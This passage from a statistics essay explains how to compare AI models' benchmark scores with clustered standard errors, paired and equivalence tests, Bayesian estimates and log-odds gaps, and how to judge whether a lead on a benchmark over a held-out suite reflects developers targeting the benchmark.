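$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. It is 0 if two results from one game are no more alike than results from different games, and 1 if all the results from a game are identical.

WITNESS has 100 results per game. With an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the standard error of the difference between Fable 5 and Astra grows by a factor of √20.8, or about 4.6, from 1.5 to 6.6 points. The 1,700 levels then contain about as much information as 82 independent ones, and the 95% interval for Fable 5's lead runs from about −12 to 14 points.

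The standard error depends heavily on *ρ*. Qiu measured *ρ* at about 0.74 for templates in GSM-Symbolic and about 0.04 for software projects in SWE-bench Verified. For WITNESS, those values would give standard errors of about 13 and 3 points, respectively.

Astra's results offer a rough check on the assumed *ρ* of 0.2. Suppose its 75 incomplete runs went equally well in every game. The standard error of Astra's own score would then be about 7 points if its ten complete runs all came from two games, and about 2 points if they came from ten different games. The assumed *ρ* gives 4.6 points, roughly in the middle.

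Other models' results could give a better estimate of *ρ*. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the results of 10 AI systems to predict how much more the scores of 119 others would vary if 40 tasks came from only a few projects. For two or more projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median result, and three systems worked nearly as well. Ning and colleagues tested 16 models besides Fable 5 and Astra, so they could estimate *ρ* for WITNESS in the same way.

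Adding runs of the same games would barely reduce the standard error. With *ρ* at 0.2, going from five to ten runs per game lowers it from 6.64 to 6.58 points, while doubling the number of games lowers it to 4.7.

Uncertainty is also hard to measure with few clusters. One common method, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the results and records how much the score changes. In Qiu's tests on GSM-Symbolic, the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. An interval calculated this way from 17 games would probably be somewhat too narrow.

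### Comparing models game by game

Fable 5 and Astra played the same games, and the calculation so far ignores this. If an obscure rule defeats both models, it lowers both scores but says little about which model is better. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each game and then averages those differences, which removes much of the shared difficulty. Its standard error is

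$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across games. If *r* is 0.5, the WITNESS standard error falls from 6.6 to 4.7 points, and if *r* is 0.8, it falls to 3.0. Pairing wouldn't turn Fable 5's lead in levels solved into a significant one unless *r* were about 0.99.

Such a high correlation is unlikely, because Astra completed ten runs and Fable 5 only two. Models can have nearly equal totals while succeeding on different tasks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of results changed from right to wrong between the two versions and 8.5% from wrong to right.

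For yes-or-no results on independent items, the paired standard error of a small difference between two models is roughly √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of items on which they disagree and *n* is the number of items. On a 400-item suite, the standard error is 1 point for a pair that disagrees on 4% of items and 3 points for a pair that disagrees on 36%, even if all the models have the same accuracy.

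### Those 17 games or new games

The headline WITNESS measure, RHAE-L5, seems to show a clear winner. Fable 5 scored 36.4 and Astra 27.6. Over five repeats of the whole suite, their scores had standard deviations of 3.7 and 0.9. The standard error of the 8.8-point lead is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.7^2 + 0.9^2}{5}} \approx 1.7$$

The lead is about five standard errors. With only five repeats, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of about 2.7 instead of 1.96, so it runs from about 4 to 13 points. If someone ran both models again on the same 17 games, Fable 5 would very probably win on this measure.

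Fable 5 might not win on 17 new games. The standard deviations measure how much scores vary by chance between repeats, but every repeat uses the same games. If three of the 17 happen to suit Fable 5, they raise its score in all five repeats.

One term in a formula from survey sampling, which Qiu also uses, connects the two situations. Suppose an evaluator tests *t* games but cares about *T*. The part of the variance that comes from the choice of games is

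$$\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t}$$

where *σ*<sub>b</sub> is the standard deviation between games. If the evaluator cares only about the 17 games, *t* equals *T* and this part is zero. If she cares about every game that could belong to the genre, *T* is enormous and the whole of *σ*<sub>b</sub>²/*t* remains.

Fable 5's 8.8-point lead would be statistically significant for new games only if the standard deviation of that lead across games were below about 17 points. Scores on a single game can range from 0 to 100, so the standard deviation could easily be larger. The wider uncertainty from variation between games is usually the relevant one for a held-out suite.

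Astra's lead over the full 20 levels is uncertain even on the same games. Astra scored 11.3 on RHAE-L20 (standard deviation 0.9) and Fable 5 scored 8.3 (standard deviation 2.7). The 3-point lead is about 2.4 standard errors, which is just short of statistical significance with five repeats. The apparent reversal between the introductory levels and the full games could therefore be partly due to chance.

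### The smallest difference a suite can detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest difference a test can detect at those settings is

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} \approx 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

On WITNESS, the smallest detectable difference in the share of levels solved is about 19 percentage points without pairing. With pairing, it falls to about 13 points if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and 8 points if the correlation is 0.8. Fable 5 solved only 24% of the levels, so without pairing, a rival would have to be able to solve about 43% for the comparison to reliably distinguish the two models. Measuring whether a lead shrinks from one benchmark to another is even harder, because both leads are uncertain.

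More runs help when models' results on the same question vary a lot. In Miller's invented example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. In another example, he finds that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

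### Four kinds of tie

The models tie on levels solved in WITNESS because there are too few tasks. The interval includes zero, but also differences of 10 points in either direction. More games could reveal a lead for either model or show that the two are close.

Models tie near the floor when the tasks are too hard for all of them. In the minimal WITNESS harness, Kimi K3 scored 0.00 on RHAE-L5 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.01, so anyone who saw only those scores would think the models were equally good. In the main harness, they scored 24.6 and 6.4 on the same games. The intervals around near-zero scores can be very narrow, so adding equally hard games wouldn't help separate the models. The suite needs easier tasks or a measure that credits partial progress.

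Models can also tie because they both score near the maximum. When given the written rules, Opus 5 and Astra both scored about 98 on the validation games and cleared every level. Ning and colleagues then removed the cap on efficiency, but the scores were still close, at 356 and 366. That may be because no player can use fewer moves than the shortest solution. One of the models might still be much better at games with longer or more complicated paths.

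A tie is most informative when researchers show that any difference between the models is too small to matter. The test needs enough tasks to produce a narrow interval for that difference, and the models' scores must be well away from both ends of the scale. Without the second condition, two models that both score zero on 1,000 impossible tasks would count as equivalent.

### How to show that two models are equivalent

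A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equal, because a small enough test would miss almost any difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual remedy, two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference they would still treat as negligible. They then test whether the results rule out a difference that large in one model's favour, and repeat the test for the other model. If both tests rule it out at the 5% level, they can call the models equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

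Two models can be equivalent within a set margin and still have a statistically significant difference. *NOLLI* (2026) presents puzzles in English and Korean and tests whether each model's scores in the two languages are within 10 points of each other, leaving out models that score near the floor. All 12 remaining models passed this equivalence test, although a separate test detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them.

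On WITNESS, Fable 5 and Astra are in the undecided category. The difference in levels solved is not significant, but the models have not been shown to be equivalent within 5 points either. The table assumes a *ρ* of 0.2 and shows how the result changes with the correlation between the two models' scores. The last column gives the estimated number of games needed to show equivalence within 5 points.

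| Correlation between models | Standard error with 17 games | 90% interval for Fable 5's lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | −9.5 to 12.4 | 257 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | −6.3 to 9.2 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | −3.4 to 6.4 | 52 |

If the levels were independent, the 90% interval would run from −0.9 to 3.9 and the models would pass. An evaluator who ignored the clusters would therefore claim an equivalence that the data don't support.

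The numbers of games come from the formula

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\, s_d}{M}\right)^2$$

where *s*<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the difference between the models from game to game and *M* is the margin. The formula gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is exactly zero. If one model were really 2 points better, the required number of games would roughly double, to about 260 for a correlation of 0.5. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the original figure.

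Singh gives a similar formula but uses 0.84 in place of 1.282. That value is right for detecting a difference in one direction, but showing equivalence requires both tests to succeed. With 0.84, the chance of showing equivalence between two equal models is only about 60%. Singh's example with the two compressed models therefore needs about 3,800 problems for a 2-point margin, rather than the 2,730 he gives.

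### Choosing a margin

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one wide enough for their models to pass. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

The right margin depends on how people will use the comparison. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to compare eight models at the ceiling of its scale, on the grounds that a separate group of models differed from them by 30 to 48 points. Five points would be a wide margin for levels solved on WITNESS, where it is a fifth of the best model's score. To detect even modest differences in rule discovery, an evaluator would need a narrower margin and many more games.

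### A Bayesian alternative

Bayesian methods give the probability that one model is better, which is often what readers want to know. Bowyer and colleagues start by treating every possible score from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After a model succeeds on *S* of *N* independent tasks, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*. A computer draws thousands of scores from each model's distribution and counts how often one model scores higher. When results are clustered by game, the calculation must also allow each game to have its own success rate.

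A rough calculation for levels solved on WITNESS treats all sizes of difference as equally likely at the start and the assumed correlations as known. If the two models' scores are uncorrelated across games, Fable 5 has a 59% probability of solving more levels than Astra on new games of the same kind, and the true gap has a 54% probability of being under 5 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the probabilities are 69% and 87%. Both results slightly favor Fable 5, and neither gives much confidence that the models are equivalent.

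*Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains how to decide whether a difference is negligible. Researchers define a range of negligible differences in advance, and accept that there is no meaningful difference if the whole 95% credible interval lies within that range. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the starting assumptions.

He also describes Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference of exactly zero with how well they fit a range of other differences. A factor of 3 in favour of zero counts as moderate evidence and 10 as strong. This comparison works less well for two language models, because separately trained models are unlikely to be exactly equal and the useful question is whether the gap is small.

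### Many models and single runs

The more pairs of models an evaluator compares, the more differences will appear by chance. The 18 models on WITNESS form 153 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about eight pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.03% here.

Fable 5's five-standard-error lead over Astra on RHAE-L5 has a *p*-value of about 0.5%, meaning that equally good models would produce a lead at least that large, in either direction, about once in 200 attempts. The lead is not statistically significant after correcting for all 153 pairs of models, but it is if the evaluator corrects only for the six pairs among the four highest-scoring models. An evaluator who had planned only this comparison before running the test would need no correction. The choice of measure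 creates a similar problem. WITNESS reports levels solved, completed runs and several efficiency scores, so an evaluator could pick whichever makes two models look most alike.

A group of models can be called equivalent only if every pair passes an equivalence test, which means 28 tests for eight models. Requiring every pair to pass makes a false claim of equivalence less likely, but a single noisy pair can prevent a true one.

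Most models played each DiG-bench game only once, so Battleday and colleagues don't report how results vary between runs. Single runs can still be used to estimate how a model would do on new games, because the spread of results across the 70 games includes both differences between games and luck within a run. But they can't show how much a model's score would change if it played the same games again.

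The comparison of harnesses covers only 20 of the games. If a new harness let a model win five games it had lost before, without losing any it had won, its score would rise by 25 points. But if the harness made no difference, five changed results would all go the same way about 6% of the time, so even this improvement would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

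## Does a lead on the benchmark and a tie on the held-out suite show targeting?

A lead on the target benchmark and a tie on a held-out suite don't by themselves show targeting. The argument for targeting requires model A's lead over model B to be larger on the benchmark than on the held-out suite, so evaluators have to test the difference between the two leads. Even a real difference can have other causes, such as unequal harnesses.

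### Testing the difference between two gaps

Researchers often compare two results by noting that one is statistically significant and the other isn't. Gelman and Stern (2006) warn against this in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. An earlier post on Gelman's blog gives an example in which two experiments find effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

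The mistake is possible even when the *p*-values are far apart. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that results with *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.2 need not differ significantly. If the two estimates have equal standard errors, their difference is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

Two equally significant leads can also differ greatly in size. A Lancaster University summary of Gelman and Stern's paper compares an effect of 27 (standard error 12.5) with an effect of 2.7 (standard error 1.2). Both are about 2.2 standard errors from zero, but the first is ten times as large.

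Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 independent tasks on a target benchmark and another 100 on a held-out suite. A solves 75 of the benchmark tasks and B solves 60, but each solves 30 of the held-out tasks. To compare the gaps, it helps to convert the scores to odds, the number of successes per failure. A's odds on the benchmark are 75 to 25, or 3, and B's are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If A solves *a* of *n* tasks and B solves *b*, the log-odds gap and its standard error are

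$$G = \ln\frac{a}{n-a} - \ln\frac{b}{n-b}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{n-a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{n-b}}$$

The last column of the table shows *z*, the gap divided by its standard error. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| | A | B | Log-odds gap | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target benchmark | 75 | 60 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| Held-out suite | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
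| Difference between the gaps | | | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.6 |

These results don't establish targeting. A's lead on the benchmark is significant and the held-out scores are identical, but the difference between A's leads on the two suites is not significant (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 1.55). The results are therefore compatible with a lead of the same size on both suites.

If A had solved 90 of the benchmark tasks, the gap there would have been 1.79. The difference between the gaps would then have had a standard error of 0.50 and a *z* of 3.6, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

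Medical researchers use a similar test, called a test for interaction, to check whether a treatment works better in one group of patients than in another. These tests usually have low power, and *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* notes that researchers sometimes raise the significance threshold from 5% to 10%, a change they should agree on in advance. The result in the table has a *p*-value of about 11%, so it would narrowly miss even the 10% threshold.

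An evaluator would need about 310 tasks in each suite to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.69 between the gaps. Detecting a lead of the same size on the benchmark alone would take about 155 tasks. These figures treat the tasks and the four scores as independent.

The same test is inconclusive for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, which scored 54.8% and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort but solved about the same number of levels in Ning and colleagues' games. If every ARC-AGI-3 game score were either 0 or 100, and results from the same WITNESS game had a correlation of 0.2, the difference between the log-odds gaps would be about 1.08 with a standard error of 0.54. That gives a *z* of 2.0, almost exactly at the threshold. A similar calculation with the efficiency score for the first five WITNESS levels gives a *z* of about 1.4. Comparing the models game by game might give a clearer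 result, but the harnesses would still differ.

### Why percentage gaps mislead

The size of a gap in percentage points depends on how hard the tasks are. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes this dependence. Its simplest version, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use to rate benchmark questions, gives the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty *b* as

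$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The log-odds of success are then $\theta - b$, so the log-odds gap between two models is the same on every task. If A's ability is one unit above B's, A's lead in percentage points varies as follows.

| Tasks | B's score | A's score | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| Medium | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| Very easy | 95% | 98% | 3 |

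An evaluator who compared percentage points could therefore mistake the held-out suite's greater difficulty for evidence of targeting. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40% on the benchmark and by 10% to 5% on the held-out suite, with 400 tasks in each. A's lead falls from 20 percentage points to 5, and a test of that drop gives a *z* of 3.8. In log-odds, however, the lead falls only from 0.81 to 0.75, which gives a *z* of 0.2. The choice of scale matters much less when the held-out scores are identical. In the earlier example with scores of 75, 60, 30 and 30, both scales give a *z* of 1.6.

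A medical trial shows how much the choice of scale can matter. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) examines whether giving ultrasound scans to infants with suspected hip problems reduced later treatment. When doctors strongly suspected a problem, the share of infants treated was 97% without the scan and 68% with it. When their suspicion was moderate, the shares were 32% and 28%. The effect differed significantly between the two groups when measured in odds ratios or percentage points, but not when measured as a ratio of treatment rates.

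White and Elbourne recommend choosing in advance the scale on which the effect is most likely to be equal across groups. They add that changing the scale can usually remove a difference in the size of an effect, but not in its direction. If B clearly overtakes A on the held-out suite, no choice of scale will turn that into a constant lead for A. A statistical tie is less decisive, because A may still have a small lead.

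### What log-odds assume

A log-odds gap calculated from total scores fairly measures an ability gap only if the tasks in a suite are about equally hard. Suppose half the tasks are four units easier than B's ability and half are four units harder. B scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores only 52%, because nearly every task is either too easy or too hard to separate them. If every task had matched B's ability, the better model would have scored 73%.

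Sun and colleagues studied how difficulty varies within 25 benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions were far from evenly spread between the easiest and the hardest. The researchers also proved that if a model improves only in a range of difficulty where a benchmark has no questions, no number of reruns can reveal the improvement. Adding three rewritten questions to each benchmark shrank the combined width of its three largest gaps in difficulty by 21% to 39%.

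Log-odds comparisons also assume that both suites are equally sensitive to ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, allow the sensitivity to vary. They predict a model's score on a whole benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. If A's log-odds lead is 0.7 on the benchmark and 0.2 on the held-out suite, a slope 3.5 times as steep on the benchmark would explain the difference perfectly. Two models' scores can't rule this out, so evaluators need results from many other models to estimate the slopes.

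They should also fit both suites in a single analysis. As *BRIDGE* (2026) notes, item response scales have no fixed zero or unit, so a gap of 0.5 in one analysis isn't necessarily the same size as a gap of 0.5 in another.

The simplest item response models also assume one underlying ability. If A's training improved only its ability to read grids, a single number could not describe its improvement on both grid games and text games.

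### Other causes of a real difference

#### Unequal harnesses

On the WITNESS games, Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew by 11.5 points when the raw grid replaced the text board. That is about 3.5 times the standard error of the change, based on the variation between repeated runs. An evaluator who used the raw grid for the benchmark and the text board for the held-out suite could easily mistake the resulting difference in leads for targeting.

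The remedy is to use one harness for both models on both suites. Repeating the whole comparison in a second harness would also show whether A's lead is still larger on the benchmark or was larger only under certain settings.

#### A different mix of skills

Model A may be better at something the benchmark requires and the held-out suite doesn't, such as recognising moving objects. Earlier versions of the same model can help test this. If A's predecessor was finished before the benchmark came out and already had the same pattern of strengths, targeting that benchmark can't explain the pattern. This check is of little use for ARC-AGI-3, because models from before its release scored close to zero.

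An even better comparison is with a copy of A trained the same way but without the suspect material. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes such an experiment, in which researchers added test questions to one model's initial training and compared it with an otherwise identical model on the leaked benchmark and another test of the same ability. After initial training, the leak made little difference to scores on the leaked mathematics benchmark, but a gap appeared after later stages of training.

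Outsiders, who can't make such a twin, can still test A and B on several suites that are progressively less similar to the benchmark. *ConStat* (2024) uses three kinds: reworded versions of the benchmark's questions, newly generated questions of the same kind, and a different benchmark for the same task. For GSM8K, the least similar is MathQA, another set of mathematics problems.

Distant suites are important because reworded questions can miss most of the effect of a leak. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the exact wording of test questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points more than on questions that had not leaked, but accuracy on paraphrases the models had never seen also rose by 19 points. Comparing the original questions with the paraphrases would have shown an advantage of only about 6 points.

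For ARC-AGI-3, a nearby suite could use new games on the same engine. *Continual-ARC* includes 25 such games, chosen so that the model Kimi solved 28% of their levels, the same as on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. When Kimi ran on its maker's servers, it solved 27% of the new levels and 33% of the public ones, a difference of about one standard error. Another model, not used in the selection, solved 43% of the new levels and 40% of the public ones. The new games are therefore roughly as hard as the public ones for these two models, but no person has played the new games.

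An evaluator could then test the models on text versions of ARC-AGI-3 games, like the five that Battleday and colleagues made, and on path puzzles. If A's lead disappears on equally hard new games that use the same engine, it was probably specific to the benchmark. If the lead survives there but disappears when the games become text, A's skill at reading the grid is a better explanation. A gradual decline is harder to interpret, because either targeting or a real but narrow skill could cause it.

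#### A benchmark chosen for its surprising score

People tend to investigate a benchmark after a model does unexpectedly well on it. Suppose A's true lead over B is the same on 20 benchmarks, and each measured lead has a standard error of 0.31 in log-odds. The largest measured lead will on average be about 0.58 too high, which is almost as large as the lead in the invented example. A's lead will probably be smaller on a new suite, even if nobody targeted the benchmark.

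This is regression to the mean, and it can also occur within one benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that researchers who use the same data to pick out suspicious questions and to measure a model's accuracy can find apparent inflation without contamination. Its remedy is to measure accuracy on data not used in the selection.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing both the benchmark and the held-out suite before they see any scores. If they have already chosen the benchmark because of a surprising result, they can measure the lead again on fresh tasks from that benchmark. A lead that persists was not just luck, although it could still come from targeting.

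#### Ordinary differences between suites

Two different suites will rarely produce the same gap, so an evaluator needs to know how much gaps normally vary. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original questions and paraphrases. On HellaSwag, even clean models did about 21 points better on the originals, because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. Without the clean models for comparison, the researchers would have mistaken that difference for contamination.

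Opoku and Banahene handle this by testing models on a private set of questions, each in several wordings. No model could have seen these questions, so prior exposure can't explain any difference in scores between wordings. The researchers then assume that, without exposure, the difference on the public benchmark would be within a chosen amount of the private one, and report how their conclusion changes as that amount grows.

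The same method applies to the difference between two models' gaps. In the example where A solved 90 benchmark tasks, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.82 to 2.77. This is still evidence of something unusual if gaps between untargeted models normally vary by up to 0.5 between such suites, but not if they vary by up to 1, because the interval then overlaps the normal range. The evaluator could estimate the normal variation from other pairs of models, ideally ones with no known reason to have targeted the benchmark.

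### Open and closed models

*How far behind are open models* compares open-weight and closed models, and it illustrates several of these problems. For each of 17 benchmarks, it sets a series of score thresholds and records how many months after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later.

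Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The post suggests that their developers had trained towards the public tests or failed to filter out all the test data. Measuring the gap in months avoids comparing percentage points on tests of different difficulty, but it assumes that a month of progress means much the same on each benchmark.

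The post gives three other possible causes of the gap. Evaluators often run open models through outside companies to protect private questions, and faulty setups at those companies may lower the scores. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category were private, so a difference in skills may explain part of the gap. The first model to cross a threshold also tends to have been lucky, which favours closed models if evaluators test more of them. Running every model through the same provider on both public and private benchmarks would rule out the first cause, and matching the subjects of the public and private tests would help with the second.

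### Predicting a score from general ability

An evaluator can predict A's benchmark score from its results on many other tests instead of comparing A with a single rival. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. A large positive residual means A did better on this benchmark than its results on the other tests suggest.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains why such predictions can work. It uses principal component analysis, which combines benchmark scores into a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave fairly similar, positive weights to tests of science, mathematics, coding and other skills, so the post calls it general capability.

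The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so the post calls it "Claudiness".

Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in residuals when they fitted their equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that the companies emphasised different skills. These residuals don't show that a company targeted the benchmark itself, since a general effort to improve coding would also raise a model's score on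 SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose model A is suspected of targeting a benchmark, and its capability, estimated from other benchmarks, is 2.5. The target benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and the held-out suite a difficulty of 2.9, both with a slope of 2. The equation predicts scores of 73% on the target and 31% on the held-out suite. If A actually scores 90% and 30%, its residuals are about +1.2 and −0.05 in log-odds. If other models' residuals are typically around 0.5, only A's target result is unusual. As with a lead over a rival, the evaluator still has to test the difference between the two residuals.

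The estimate of A's capability must exclude the target benchmark, or A's surprising score on it will raise the prediction. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, so a residual may partly reflect which settings evaluators tried.

General capability also predicts differences between old and new models better than differences between rivals released at the same time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It notes that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, because a much newer model will outrank an old one on almost any test.

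A single general level may predict puzzle scores especially poorly. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fitted four abilities instead of one and predicted omitted scores much better. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test mainly defined one of the four, which the post calls fluid intelligence. A model could therefore have a large residual on a puzzle benchmark simply because it is better at puzzles than at other tasks.

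Predicting the score from this puzzle ability would be fairer, but it could hide targeting. Two of the three tests that best define the ability come from ARC Prize, so practice on ARC-style puzzles would raise a model's estimated ability as well as its score on a new ARC benchmark. The estimates are also uncertain, because the data contained only 6% of the possible scores and the analysis required extra assumptions to produce an answer.

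Epoch AI notes that models may improve on many tests at once because the tests draw on one underlying ability, or because developers work separately on every skill that customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. If developers work on most of the benchmarks in an index, they will also raise the general level and the score it predicts, so a small residual won't show that a gain came from general ability.

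### What each pattern supports

Comparing models also fails to detect targeting that the models share. Xiao and Cheng found a rank correlation of 0.997 between a leaderboard based on original questions and one based on paraphrases, across 47 public models. Contamination that raises every model's score by a similar amount barely changes their order. Similarly, if A and B both gained 20 points from practising for a benchmark, the gap between them would be the same as if neither had practised.

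In the table, a tie means a narrow interval around zero with neither model near the minimum or maximum score.

| Target benchmark | Held-out suite | What the pattern supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads | A leads | A is better at the skills the two suites share. If the leads are similar in log-odds, there is no sign that A gained more from targeting than B. | Both models may have targeted the benchmark, or A may have practised the whole genre. |
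| A leads | Tie | If the difference between the gaps is significant, part of A's lead is specific to the benchmark or its test conditions. | Targeting by A, unequal harnesses, a different mix of skills, or a benchmark chosen for its surprising score. |
| Tie | A leads | A is better at the held-out tasks, and the benchmark doesn't show this advantage. | Targeting by B, a skill that only the held-out suite requires, or a harness that suits A. |
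| Tie | Tie | The models are about equally good at both sets of tasks. | Both may have targeted the benchmark equally, or may differ on tasks of a difficulty that neither suite covers. |
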